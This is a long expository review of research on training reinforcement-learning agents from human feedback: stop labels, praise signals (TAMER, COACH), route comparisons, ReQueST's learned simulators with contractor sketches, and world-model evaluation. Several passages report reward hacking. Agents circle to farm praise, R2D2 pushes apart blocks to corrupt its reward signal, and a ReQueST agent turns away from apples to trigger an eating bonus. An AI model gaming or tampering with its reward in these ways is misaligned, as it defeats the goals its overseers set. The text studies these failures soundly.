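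The tests used a highway simulator and a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical hazard. For each task, Gelo and colleagues generated 5,000 episodes, including many from agents trained to ignore safety. An automated evaluator supplied every stop label. On the highway, the evaluator stopped the car when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle.

Redistribution reduced violations roughly fivefold. On the highway, the agent's return did not differ significantly from that of an agent trained without safety costs (p = 0.35), although with so few training runs the test could easily miss a moderate drop in return. Redistribution also led to fewer violations than the original stop labels or a classifier that estimated how dangerous each step was. This advantage remained when the researchers moved the stops by as much as 15 steps or flipped 20% of the safety labels.

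With a very strict safety budget, the car left the highway. It had learned from labels that counted only closeness to other vehicles as unsafe, so leaving the road was not penalized. A human supervisor would presumably have stopped the car. A more moderate budget kept it moving forward at a safe distance from other vehicles, but the labels still did not count leaving the road as unsafe.

People may also stop a car before it does anything unsafe. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated teacher that is more likely to stop the agent the more danger it expects ahead:

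P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × expected future cost)

The constant α sets how cautious the teacher is, and a discount factor sets how far ahead it looks. If α is 1 and a hazard with a cost of 1 is certain to come in five steps, the teacher has a 28% probability of stopping the agent with a discount factor of 0.8, and 58% with 0.97.

The agent learned to avoid hazards from this teacher alone. Poletti and colleagues also showed 100 volunteers videos of a simulated robot and asked when they would stop it. They plot the answers for four episodes, and in three of these, at least one of the discount factors they tried brought the simulated stop close to the volunteers' median. This is a fairly lenient test, because the best factor could differ between episodes. If people regularly stop early, their labels will fall on states that are still safe. Gelo and colleagues' test with shifted stops does not cover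 this case, because their shifts were as likely to be late as early.

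## Studies of people judging navigation and driving

In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks using Strong and Weak Human Supervision*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) asked a driving instructor to mark video-game frames as good or bad, and a car learned from the labels to keep to one lane. The instructor only had to judge what was already on the screen, which is easier than predicting trouble in time to stop a robot.

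### An hour of driving, frame by frame

The game was Assetto Corsa, a commercial racing simulator. The researchers could record the screen but could not read the car's position, so they had no true reward from which to write a script, and the task required a learned reward.

A person first drove for about two hours, as fast as possible and ignoring the lane markings, and a network learned to copy the steering. The instructor then labelled about 30,000 new frames, roughly an hour of driving. A frame got 1 if the car was in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road, and −1 otherwise. A reward network learned to predict these labels from the images. Finally, the car trained for about five days of game time, with the reward network's output as its only reward.

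The software saved a frame every 0.1 seconds instead of choosing frames with an acquisition function, so neighbouring frames were almost identical and the 30,000 labels covered far fewer than 30,000 different situations. Such labels are also quick to collect. Answering 30,000 separate queries would take 25 hours at three seconds each, the fastest rate among Christiano and colleagues' contractors, whereas someone watching continuous driving only has to react when the car changes lane.

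Hilleli and El-Yaniv set aside a fifth of their recorded frames for validation, and the reward network agreed with the instructor on 97% of them. If they picked these frames at random, nearly every one had a close copy in the training data, so the 97% is weak evidence of how well the network would judge unfamiliar roads. The car also practiced on the same track that the lane labels came from. A simpler reward, for being on the road and facing the right way, worked on a track that was not in the training data.

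After practice, the car earned more lane reward than the human demonstrator, whose average was below zero. The demonstrator wasn't trying to stay in a lane, so this doesn't show that the car drives better. More interestingly, an hour of good-or-bad labels taught the car a goal that the demonstrations did not contain.

How well the car kept its lane is less certain, because the researchers scored its driving with the learned reward, so reward hacking would have raised the score. The instructor could have checked for reward hacking by labelling a sample of frames from the trained car. The test was also easy, with no other traffic and a fixed speed of 50 km/h.

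Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator*, added a second set of labels, for safety. To get unsafe examples, a person deliberately drove along the edge of the road and beyond it. A network trained on these labels handed control to a safe driving policy whenever the current frame looked too risky. This considerably reduced accidents, mostly early in the agent's practice. As with Kazantzidis and colleagues' driver, someone had to seek out danger, but here they did it in the game itself rather than in a learned model of it.

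A script could have done almost the same job as the instructor, because whether a car is in a given lane is a matter of fact and does not depend on how well the car drove a minute earlier.

### Why praise can keep an agent from finishing

Lane keeping has no endpoint, so a car that tries to earn approval for as long as possible does what the instructor wants. The same approach can fail badly in the many navigation tasks that end at a goal.

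Much of the evidence comes from TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A person watches an agent and gives rewards and punishments, for instance by pressing one of two keys. People take a moment to react, so TAMER spreads each signal over the last few steps. It learns to predict the person's signal for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal, without accounting for later signals.

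How far ahead a reinforcement learning agent looks depends on the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Programmers rarely set γ below 0.9 when they write the reward themselves. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noted that researchers who used human reward had usually chosen a lower γ, and tried to explain why this worked.

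Their explanation starts from the fact that people mostly give positive signals. In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one had given more reward than punishment, and the exception had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave them more reward than punishment.

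Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 0.2 for every step that looks sensible and 1 for reaching a goal five steps away, where the episode ends. The agent can walk to the goal, earning 0.2 for each of the first four steps and 1 for the last, or it can circle forever and earn 0.2 at every step.

| Discount factor | Circling for ever | Finishing, episode ends | Finishing, then starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
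| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 3.28 |
| 0.99 | 20.00 | 1.75 | 35.68 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth more than eleven times as much as finishing. Both plans earn the same for the first four steps. After that, finishing earns a single reward of 1, while circling earns continuing approvals worth 0.2/(1 − γ) in total. Finishing is therefore better only if γ is below 0.8, however far away the goal is. At 0.99, the trainer would have to give more than 20 for reaching the goal, a hundred times the usual approval, and at 1 no finite reward would be enough.

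A low discount factor also causes problems. At 0.5, the value of finishing is less than 0.04 higher than that of the alternative, so a small error in the reward model could reverse the choice. At 0, the agent has no reason to prefer the goal until it is one step away, so the trainer has to guide it there by approving of steps towards the goal more than of other steps.

Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem, and they tested for it in two ways. They trained new agents on the reward models of the 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car, using different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 models led to that result. The agents collected more predicted human reward as they got worse at the task.

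Those 19 people had trained a short-sighted agent and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. So in the other test, 42 online workers each trained a robot live on a 30-cell grid, with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success still fell as the discount factor rose. In 35 of the 42 reward models, the robot could earn a positive total reward by going around a loop.

At 0.99 and above, most trainers adapted by giving more punishment than reward, and one person in the 0.9 group wrote that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." But half of the people who mostly punished their robot still left a loop in which it could collect net positive reward.

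#### Making the goal a new beginning

Knox and Stone found a way to keep the agent far-sighted. When the robot reaches the goal, it returns to the start and keeps collecting reward, so it no longer loses all future approval by finishing. In the example, finishing repeatedly then beats circling at every discount factor above 0, as the table's last column shows. In a new experiment with online workers, the agent succeeded about equally often at every discount factor below 1.

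The far-sighted robots were also better at finding a new route when the usual one was blocked, which is a good reason to prefer them to short-sighted ones. The researchers blocked the usual path just before the goal and gave the robots no further training. Of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99, nine found another way round. One of 14 did so at 0.9, and none did at lower values.

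However, the map was small enough for these robots to keep recalculating the value of every cell. When the planner could only explore paths starting from the robot's current position, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that praise makes familiar places look better than unvisited ones, whose estimated value is still zero. Planners for large environments usually have to focus on nearby states too, so they could have the same problem.

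ReQueST's label definitions give some protection against rewarding driving that makes no progress. In Car Racing, only new patches of road count as "good", so going round in circles earns nothing. A script applies this definition every time. If a person instead pressed "good" whenever the car was driving competently, the car would earn as much for going back and forth as for making progress.

### Praise that depends on past behaviour

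The trainers who switched to punishment were responding to their robot's behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues found the same kind of response in their virtual-dog experiment. The median rating for the same first move of a detour was +24 after bad behaviour, −23.5 after passable behaviour and −18 after good behaviour. Only the group that rated the move after bad behaviour differed significantly from the other two.

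MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's signals resemble the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the expected total reward for behaving as usual from s onward. Suppose walking through the forbidden green cells gives a total reward of 2, the detour gives 8 and the best route gives 10. Starting and completing the detour has an advantage of +6 for a dog that usually walks through the green cells, 0 for one that usually takes the detour, and −2 for one that usually takes the best route.

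The advantage function correctly predicts the sign of people's ratings for the bad and the good dog. For the passable dog it predicts a rating near zero, but the average was −18.3. People may have been losing patience, since they had already rated two episodes of the same detour and the scripted dog had ignored their ratings. The advantage function describes these ratings better than a fixed reward does, but not exactly.

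A fixed reward function has to give the move one number. If the three groups were of equal size, the number with the smallest squared error would be the average of their means, about −6.4. That is 16 points too low for people with a bad dog and 12 points too high for people with a passable one. More ratings would make the estimate of this average more precise without reducing either error.

Yes-or-no labels would have the same problem. Suppose a labeller calls a move good 80% of the time while the agent is a beginner, and 20% of the time once it has improved. With 300 early labels and 100 late ones, a reward model learns a 65% probability that the move is good. With 100 early and 300 late, it learns 35%. The task and the labeller's aim are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from when the labels were collected.

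#### Learning without a reward model

MacGlashan and colleagues address this with COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which has no reward model. A positive signal makes the agent's recent actions more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and no signal leaves their likelihood unchanged. If people's signals equal the advantage function, the agent's behaviour converges to a local optimum. A trainer can then stop praising an action once the agent has learned it.

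TAMER can unlearn correct behavior in that situation, as the researchers showed with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They gave it many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove off. Suppose TAMER estimates a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A single reward of 1 pulls the estimate for staying down towards 1, and once that estimate falls below 3, the robot moves. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

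COACH learned five behaviours on this robot in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simplest, and tended to forget them. The trainer in every case was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew how COACH used the signals, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to the 3D game Minecraft, where the agent learns from raw pixels.

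Giving up the reward model makes the feedback harder to reuse. Chirra and colleagues could use their learned cost function to train a different robot, but COACH's signals judge one agent's current behaviour and would mean something else for a better or worse agent. If a method needs a reusable reward function, it may be more practical to keep the labeller's standard steady, for example by providing a written definition of "good" or showing clips in random order.

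### Comparing routes for a delivery robot

People comparing two routes side by side have less reason to judge the robot's progress, because both routes come from the same robot at the same time. Tung and colleagues tested CRED, their method for designing informative comparisons, with 25 people recruited on a university campus. In the navigation task, participants saw two delivery routes drawn as arrows on a street map and chose the one they preferred. They answered six such queries per task, and everyone judged routes generated in three different ways.

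CRED optimised both the routes and the street surfaces. One alternative used random routes over randomly changed surfaces. The other chose routes using the current average estimate of the preferences, with some random exploration, and did not change the surfaces. The researchers then measured the correlation between the learned reward and a reference reward across many combinations of route features.

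| Routes shown | Median correlation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Random routes, random surfaces | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Routes based on the current estimate | 0.38 | 0.59 |

CRED did significantly better than both alternatives, although random routes had done about as well as CRED in Tung and colleagues' navigation simulations. The researchers attribute the difference to random routes not having to reach the customer, which makes the comparisons more varied but harder for people to interpret. Participants' median rating for ease of choosing was 6 out of 7 with CRED and 4.5 with random routes.

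The simulations could not reveal this problem because a script can score an aimless route as easily as a sensible one. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the simulated users also answered more queries than the people did and had different preferences. A study could test it by giving people and a script the same queries and the same reward to express.

The researchers told participants to teach the robot to avoid asphalt roads and mentioned that grass might use more energy. These instructions let the researchers compare the results with a reference reward, but that reward was more specific than the instructions. It subtracted 1 for each unit of distance, plus another 5 if the unit was asphalt or 2 if it was grass. Crossing one unit of asphalt therefore scored −6, and a detour over three units of grass scored −9. The reference reward favoured the asphalt in this case, although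 someone following the instructions literally would choose the grass.

Some of the gap between 0.78 and a perfect correlation may therefore come from how people read the instructions. The comparison between the three methods is more reliable, since the same people used all of them. Because people compared the routes in pairs, their answers ranked the routes but didn't show whether either route in a pair was acceptable.

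### Choosing a question the person will answer

Some people would rather approve or reject an action than take over the controls, and others may not answer certain kinds of question. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a robot choose both which states to ask about and the format of its questions. The robot already knows its task but has to learn which side effects to avoid, such as damaging grass on the way to its destination.

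The robot groups similar states and asks more questions in groups where recent answers differed most from its predictions. It then picks the format f with the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

ψ(f) is the probability that the person answers a question in format f, and C(f) is the effort an answer takes. V_f measures how far the robot's model still was from the collected answers after it last learned from this format. The square root is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used. In it, t is the current round number, n_f is how often the robot has received answers in this format, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

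Suppose a request for approval has a 90% chance of an answer, an effort of 1 and a remaining mismatch of 0.6, while a request for a correction has a 50% chance, an effort of 2 and a remaining mismatch of 0.1. Without the bonus, approval scores 1.5 and correction scores 2.5, so the robot asks for a correction. If corrections took twice the effort, their score would fall to 1.25 and the robot would ask for approval instead.

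A yes-or-no answer can also hide how severe a mistake is. In the navigation task, crossing a cell of dry grass has a penalty of 5 and crossing a cell of grass with puddles has a penalty of 10. If a person disapproves without indicating severity, the robot assumes the penalty is 10. It would then choose two cells with puddles, for a penalty of 20, over three cells of dry grass, which it expects to have a penalty of 30 but which actually have a penalty of 15. Anand and Saisubramanian also tested approval with a severity rating, which should prevent this mistake, but it performed about as well as plain approval. Both needed many more answers than corrections did. Combining approval with corrections helped considerably.

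Across four simulated tasks, choosing the format adaptively avoided side effects at least as well as the alternatives. A program simulated the answers in three tasks, including navigation, and the fourth, the Atari game Freeway, used existing recordings of people's play and eye movements, so no person answered the robot's questions. The robot also received ψ and C in advance, and the method assumes that any answer it gets is correct.

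These results show that a robot can make good use of a person's known preferences about questions, but not that it can learn those preferences or that they stay the same. The method treats the chance of an answer as constant, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which trainers gave less feedback as training went on.

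## The 3D study that replaced scripted data with human data

In the original Car Racing experiment, the data for ReQueST's dynamics model came from random driving and the judgements came from a script. Rahtz and colleagues hired contractors to provide both, and moved the task into a 3D world that the agent sees in first person.

### Apples, a cliff and two red blocks

The agent moves around an arena with three apples. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by getting close to it, and the apple then disappears. The agent sees colour images of 96 by 72 pixels, and can move forwards or backwards and turn. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate, or after 900 steps (about 15 seconds).

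In one version of the task, the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge ends the episode. The other version has two red blocks, and the distance between them signals the reward. The environment keeps the blocks about a metre apart for a reward of 0 and moves one of them r metres further away for a reward of r. Bumping into that block makes the signal wrong for a single step, while moving the other block makes it wrong for the rest of the episode. This setup imitates an agent with access to the machinery that computes its own reward.

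Both versions come in three sizes. The apples are the same distance from the agent's starting position in every size, but a larger arena puts the edge or the blocks further away, which makes it easier to stay safe.

### What the contractors did

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, 160 hours in total, and produced about 15,000 recordings with 10 million frames. The researchers told them to explore rather than collect apples. They were to look at the walls, the gate and the apples from many angles, and to eat the apples in some runs and ignore them in others, without falling off or touching a block. The work was dull, and some contractors spent whole runs standing idle or walking in a straight line, so the researchers counted idle actions to make sure such runs did not dominate the data.

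Judging the clips took far less time than the 160 hours of exploration. Rahtz and colleagues list one contractor for each of two rounds, with 700 judgements of 50-frame clips and 10 hours of work in total. However, they also state that each judgement took about 90 seconds, which would come to 17.5 hours.

Neither figure includes the researchers' own work checking and correcting the judgements. They trained a small reward model on the judgements, looked at the ones it fitted worst, corrected any mistakes, and repeated this until they found no more problems. They then trained the final reward models on the corrected judgements.

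The method also required a lot of computation. Training one dynamics model took eight graphics processors about two weeks, and each of the six arenas needed its own model. The finished agent was slow, taking about 15 minutes to complete a 15-second episode with the planning spread over 50 machines.

### How a curve replaces a label

The contractors gave their judgements as reward sketches, a format from *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019). The annotator draws a reward curve by moving a cursor along a video, while the screen shows the matching frame. Cabi and colleagues used reward sketches for robot arms that lift and stack objects. In their study, one annotator could cover hundreds of frames a minute.

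Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractors fixed heights to aim for, which they then rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| What the clip shows | Height to draw |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| An apple closer still | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
| The edge or a block too close, or a fall | −10 |
| Too blurred to tell | 0 |

The contractors were not to draw values between −10 and 0 because danger was "all or nothing". The sketch's negative values are therefore an ordinary yes-or-no safety label, while its positive values measure distance to the nearest visible apple.

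Contractors therefore had little room to apply their own idea of good behaviour. A script with access to the agent's position could have drawn nearly the same curve, and the person added only the ability to judge distances from a blurry video. The study tests whether people can apply a rule to imagined images. It provides much less evidence about what happens when people decide for themselves what counts as good.

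A sketch has the advantage of using frames in which nothing decisive happens. If the agent walks towards an apple for 50 steps without reaching it, a three-way label is "neutral" throughout, but a sketch might rise from 2.5 to 7.5, so every frame helps the reward model learn which direction is better.

#### Heights that vary between people

The reward model in the 3D study takes one frame and predicts the height of the sketch at that frame. Cabi and colleagues had avoided predicting heights directly because their annotators agreed well on which frames in an episode were better but often used different overall scales. If one person draws an approach as a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and another draws the same approach as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, a model that fits the raw heights can match neither person.

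Cabi and colleagues therefore trained their model mainly on the order of frames. If the sketch puts one frame more than 0.2 above another in the same episode, training penalizes the model unless its prediction for that frame is also higher, by at least 0.1. Both people's curves satisfy this rule equally well. Annotators reserved the top of the scale for frames where the robot had achieved its goal, and a second penalty pushes predictions above 0.9 for those frames and below 0.7 for all others. The method thus combines a ranking with a yes-or-no label for success.

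Rahtz and colleagues used only one contractor per round, so differences between people mattered less. But the same person's heights can also drift from clip to clip, and the researchers' agent was sensitive to exact values.

According to Cabi and colleagues, sketching would also be hard to use in tasks where speed matters or the behaviour repeats in cycles. Speed, at least, often matters in driving.

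#### A bonus for eating

If an agent is rewarded for being near an apple, its best plan is to walk up to one and stand there. Knox and Stone's trainers caused a similar problem when their praise kept agents from finishing. To prevent the agent from standing by the apple, Rahtz and colleagues hand-wrote an extra rule that gives it a bonus of 100 if the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The predicted reward should follow this pattern when the agent reaches an apple and the apple vanishes.

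The planner looks 100 steps ahead and discounts later rewards by 1% per step. Standing next to an apple and earning the maximum reward of 1 per step is worth about 63 in total, so a bonus of 100 for eating it makes eating the better plan if the bonus comes soon.

### The second round of queries

The researchers generated the first 500 clips by feeding random action sequences into the dynamics model. They then trained an initial reward model on the contractor's sketches of these clips.

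The other 200 clips came from a search that, as in Car Racing, started from a real frame and adjusted only the actions, following the gradient of the predicted reward back through the dynamics model. The objective was to maximize the total predicted reward for half of these clips and minimize it for the other half. These are two of the four query types in the original ReQueST. The study omitted the other two, disagreement and novelty.

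If the reward model mistakes a green smudge for an apple, the search will probably find the smudge, and the contractor will draw a 0 there.

The search could not do the same for the eating bonus, because the bonus jumps straight from 0 to 100 and provides no gradient to follow. The second round therefore searched for loopholes in the part of the reward that came from people, but not in the hand-written part.

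### Results at the cliff edge

| Agent | Source of reward | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Contractors' sketches, plus the bonus | About 2 | None by the agent during training |
| ReQueST | Contractors' three-way labels | Barely 1 | Not the focus of this comparison |
| R2D2 | True reward | 3 | Over 900 while learning, at best |
| Random actions | None | About 1 | About half of test episodes |

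R2D2 is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by acting in the real arena. It received a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each fall.

Only contractors fell during ReQueST's training, and they had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than R2D2, depending on the arena. Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent these falls. More careful contractors would presumably have brought the number closer to zero.

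R2D2 is a weak baseline for safety because the penalty of 1 is the only part of it designed to avoid accidents. The researchers tried penalties of 5 and 10, but R2D2 then failed to learn. A method that limits violations during training would be a stronger baseline. Rahtz and colleagues agree that a comparison with a learned constraint function, of the kind that Chirra and colleagues later developed, would have been invaluable.

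The researchers ran ReQueST 15 times in each arena, using three reward models with different random seeds. All three models learned from the same sketches, so the error bars measure variation due to chance in training and testing, but not how much the results would change with a different contractor.

The finished agents were about as safe when the researchers removed every recording with an unsafe state, trained new dynamics models, and collected new sketches of the clips these models produced. This result bears on an old worry about ReQueST, that a dynamics model trained only on safe behaviour cannot depict danger. The agents probably stayed safe because people who explore carefully still see the edge from close up, and the contractor drew −10 for being near it, so the agents did not need an accurate picture of a fall. Rahtz and colleagues note that not every danger has a warning zone like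 this. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

### The red blocks

In the arenas with blocks, R2D2 hardly learned to collect apples. Instead, it learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept the reward signal high for the rest of the episode and outweighed the reward for eating. Only ReQueST could do the task.

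This is a real advantage, but much of it comes from the experiment's design. ReQueST uses a network to compute reward from images, so the agent gets no reward for moving the blocks, and the contractors had marked being close to a block as bad. R2D2, by contrast, had to learn from a signal it could corrupt. The result is good evidence that a reward signal the agent can corrupt is dangerous, but weaker evidence about the quality of human labels.

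The ReQueST agent touched the blocks more often than it fell off the cliff. Rahtz and colleagues say this is because the blocks are hard to avoid in the smaller arenas, where they stand between the agent and the apples.

### How many sketches were enough

The agent's performance improved gradually with more sketches, up to around 250. At 90 seconds each, 250 sketches take one person a little over six hours.

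The plateau may mean that the task needs few judgements, or that something else was limiting the agent. If the dynamics model produces flickering apples, or the bonus fails to trigger at the right moment, another 400 sketches of the same clips will not help much. The plateau is an encouraging sign that this task needs few labels, but I would not expect the number 250 to carry over to another task.

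### Good, unsafe and neutral labels from people

The second row of the table reports the closest test of ReQueST's original answer format with human labellers. Contractors labelled a moment "good" if the agent ate an apple, "unsafe" if it was near the edge or a block, and "neutral" otherwise. This reward model received five consecutive frames at a time because a single frame cannot show that an apple has just vanished.

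The agent could barely eat one apple consistently, performing about as well as random actions. It also struggled in the arenas with blocks.

Rahtz and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to the scarcity of successful examples in the random clips, not to human labelling. Only about 10 of the 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. The clips contain up to 25,000 frames in total, so if each of the 10 events is visible in about five frame stacks, roughly 0.2% of the training examples show what the agent is supposed to do.

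A perfect script would also have found only about 10 examples of "good" in the same 500 clips. Reddy and colleagues' scripted experiments avoided this shortage because every new patch of road in Car Racing was good and the search could jump anywhere in the unit square.

A reward model trained on only 10 examples of apples being eaten gives little guidance to the second round of queries, which searches for high predicted reward and should in principle have produced more examples. Rahtz and colleagues also suspect that three-way labels make the search itself harder. With a sketch-based reward, turning slightly towards an apple raises the total slightly, so the search can improve the actions in small steps. With three-way labels, the total stays almost the same until the whole sequence of actions happens to end with an apple being eaten. They could not test this because the reward models were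 too poor.

Human error may have made things worse, but nobody measured by how much. When good examples are this rare, even a low error rate can matter. If the contractor wrongly marked 1% of the other 490 clips as showing an apple being eaten, that would add about 5 false examples to the 10 true ones, and a third of the clips labelled good would be wrong.

Even careful contractors could make such mistakes, because apples in the generated video sometimes disappeared before the agent reached them and sometimes remained after it had. A contractor who sees an apple vanish in front of the agent and marks "good" is describing the clip correctly, and the error comes from the dynamics model. The possible causes are therefore too few examples, misleading video and labelling errors, and the experiment provides firm evidence only for the first.

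The shortage was also avoidable. The researchers had checked that the contractors' own recordings contained a good number of eaten apples. Cabi and colleagues first had people annotate demonstrations of the task, so their reward models were trained on examples of success from the start. A set of clips containing, say, 100 eaten apples, labelled once by a contractor and once by a script that replays the same actions in the real arena, would have helped considerably to separate the three causes.

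The agent learned from the sketches how far away the apples were, but it learned to eat them from the hand-written bonus. Rahtz and colleagues did not apply this bonus to their baselines, so the agent trained on three-way labels had to learn to eat from human feedback. A similar hand-written aid, such as a small reward for having an apple in view, might have helped it considerably.

The poor result therefore concerns the "good" label. The "unsafe" label survived into the successful version almost unchanged, as the all-or-nothing −10.

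### Why the sketch-trained agent still failed

Even the better agent left about one apple in three. To find out why, the researchers steered through the dynamics model by hand from the point where an episode had gone wrong and watched how the predicted reward changed. They also looked at the imagined futures that the planner had rejected. In one episode, the agent had an apple in view but turned and walked away. One of the rejected futures had the agent walking to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it.

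Cases this clear were rare. More often, the predicted reward rose and fell as the apple in the imagined video flickered, or failed to rise steadily as the agent approached it. Over long sequences, the whole scene could become a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor video caused most of the reward model's mistakes, both directly and by making distances hard for the contractors to judge. But they can't rule out that precise heights are hard to draw consistently.

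Small errors in the height of the predicted reward mattered because of the bonus. If the predicted reward peaks at 0.68 just before the apple vanishes, the bonus does not trigger, and the planner gains little by eating it. If the peak is 0.72, the bonus triggers and the planner gets 100.

The agent also learned to get the bonus without eating an apple. It walked up to an apple until the predicted reward was high, then turned sharply away. The apple left the picture, the predicted reward dropped, and the bonus triggered as if the agent had eaten the apple. The agent could then turn back and repeat this.

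More sketches would not have fixed this, because the contractors were told to draw 0 as soon as no apple was visible. A reward model that had learned their sketches perfectly would still drop to 0 when the agent turned away. The error was in the rule that used these correct labels. Rahtz and colleagues concluded that they should have asked at the start whether a model given one frame at a time could detect eating.

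#### Choosing settings without a safe test

Machine learning researchers usually set aside some labelled data and choose the model that predicts it best. That worked poorly here because a reward model's error on held-out sketches correlated only weakly with how well the agent performed. One reason is that the clips came from random or optimised actions, while the deployed agent meets other situations. Another is that a model with a small average error can still make errors around 0.7, where they decide whether the bonus triggers.

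Rahtz and colleagues tried to build a better test set by carefully sketching clean approaches to an apple themselves, but gave up because doing this for six arenas took too long. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena and seeing which did best. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world task.

This weakens the safety claim, because the count of unsafe events during training leaves out any falls off the edge by badly tuned agents while the researchers were comparing settings. A team working with a real vehicle would have to accept such accidents or find another way to choose settings.

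### What changed besides the labeller

| | Car Racing, 2019 | Apple collection, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 2D racing game | First-person 3D arena |
| Who judges | Script | Contractors |
| Answer | Good, unsafe, neutral | Curve with a height for each frame |
| Data for the dynamics model | Random driving | People exploring carefully |
| Dynamics model | Smaller | Larger, with training on predictions up to 150 steps ahead |
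| Reward model | Four classifiers | One network that predicts heights, plus a hand-written bonus |
| Chosen queries | Four types | Highest and lowest predicted reward |

The 3D arena makes learning harder because it is more difficult to predict than a flat racetrack, but sketches make learning easier because they carry more information than labels. The agent's partial success therefore doesn't show that people did as well as a script would have.

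The study did not test ReQueST in the same arena with scripted sketches. The researchers had the game's code, so they could have replayed each clip's actions, measured the true distance to the nearest visible apple, and drawn the sketch automatically. R2D2 learned from the true reward, but it is a different algorithm and trains in the real arena, so the gap between two apples and three reflects those differences as well as the effect of the labels.

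The study was the first to show that people could understand a learned simulator's 3D video well enough to train an agent from it. This took 170 to 180 hours of contractors' time.

### Whether blurred video is still the limit

Rahtz and colleagues expected progress in image and video generation to remove their main obstacle. Learned simulators, now usually called world models, have since come to produce far sharper images, and several groups have asked people to judge the simulators' output. Most of this work involves robot arms handling objects. People usually decide whether a simulated attempt succeeded, which lets researchers compare control programs (policies) without running a robot.

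The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's Veo 2 video model to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show. Human evaluators gave each eight-second simulated episode a yes-or-no verdict. Compared with real trials, these verdicts ranked eight policies accurately, but the predicted success rates were too low for all of them.

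The same team used the simulator to look for danger, which is also the purpose of ReQueST's low-reward queries. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when asked to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when asked to close the laptop. The researchers then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. They selected these examples and gave no count of the dangers the simulator missed.

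*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to learning from yes-or-no labels on imagined trajectories. For each task, a policy attempted 400 imagined runs, and people picked out successes. The researchers kept 25 to 50 of these, or 6% to 12% of the runs, compared with 2% of the clips in the apple task. They then trained the policy to imitate them, and its real-world success rate on unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. Imitation makes better use of a rare success because the policy copies every step of it, whereas a reward model has to learn what made it a success. But the method learns nothing from the rejected runs, so it has no equivalent of an "unsafe" label.

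#### Clear pictures of the wrong outcome

People can now usually tell what they are looking at in short clips. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed three volunteers imagined clips of a robot arm moving a cup and let them answer "successful", "failed" or "unclear". Each volunteer judged 40 clips. None of them chose "unclear", and they agreed closely with one another.

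The volunteers were often wrong about what would really happen because the video, though clear, showed the wrong outcome. Fifteen of the action sequences had failed on the real arm. In 8 of the 15 matching clips, which came from a simulator adapted to the scene using successful examples, most of the volunteers saw a success.

*MiraBench* (2026) gives an example of this "optimism bias". The instructions describe a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the simulator shows a successful lift with no visual flaws. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data that mostly showed successes. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people annotated the outcomes of imagined runs, and a baseline simulator often showed failed grasps succeeding. A model trained to follow actions more faithfully cut the average error in success rates from about 13 percentage points to 7.

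Simulators can also underestimate success, as Guo and colleagues found theirs tended to do. *PiL-World* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested that simulator on a cube-sorting task, and three judges saw success in 11.5% of imagined attempts, compared with 83.3% of real ones. For *PiL-World*'s own simulator, which was trained on failures as well as successes, the figure was 68.3%.

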